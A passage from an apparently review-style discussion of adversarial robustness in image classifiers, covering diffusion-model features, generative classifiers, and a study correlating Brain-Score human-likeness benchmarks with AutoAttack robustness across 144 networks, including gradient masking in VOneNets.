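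*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained a small classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model. The best version was 56% accurate under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which is lower than the accuracy of the best methods designed for robustness. These features seem to offer real protection, but less than the result for Stable Diffusion suggests.

The benefit may come from learning to remove noise rather than learning to generate images. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) reports that a diffusion classifier was unusually good at recognizing sketches, while two generative classifiers of other types were not. Recognizing sketches is a different test from resisting attacks, but noise was also essential to VOneNet and the wavelet network, and it raised the ResNet-50's shape bias.

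*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers can also cope better when test images differ from the training images in realistic ways, though diffusion-based ones are currently too slow for practical use. Reznik and colleagues point out that no one has yet tested whether generative classifiers have more human-like category boundaries on ImageNet-scale images.

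### Likeness and robustness across 144 networks

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested whether more human-like networks tend to be more robust. They evaluated 144 networks on 105 Brain-Score benchmarks, which cover brain recordings, human behaviour and accuracy on difficult images. They measured robustness using AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets of up to 1/255.

With the largest budget, a network's average score on brain recordings explained only 3% of the variance in robustness, and its average score on human behaviour explained almost none. With the smallest budget, a quarter as large, the figures were 9% and 6%. Dapello's correlation of 0.85 corresponds to 72% of the variance, but it was for a single set of V1 recordings. Averaging many benchmarks could hide a strong link with a few of them.

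Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. With the largest budget, more robust networks tended to have higher shape bias and to predict V2 responses to textures better. But many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness, so the more robust networks were often less like people on those tests. With 105 benchmarks, some correlations will also arise by chance.

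Hoak and colleagues left out seven VOneNets because AutoAttack did not work on them. They blame gradient masking, which obscures the gradients an attack needs without removing the network's weaknesses, and suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated VOneNet's robustness. Su and Kempe's results with stronger attacks support this, though AutoAttack's failure alone doesn't prove it.

The most robust networks had similar scores across the benchmarks, while the vulnerable ones varied widely. Hoak and colleagues take this as a sign that particular kinds of human likeness lead to robustness. But some of the networks were adversarially trained, and Qian's comparison of networks with monkeys showed that such networks can resemble one another without being more like a primate. Shared training could therefore explain some of the similarity in the robust networks' scores.
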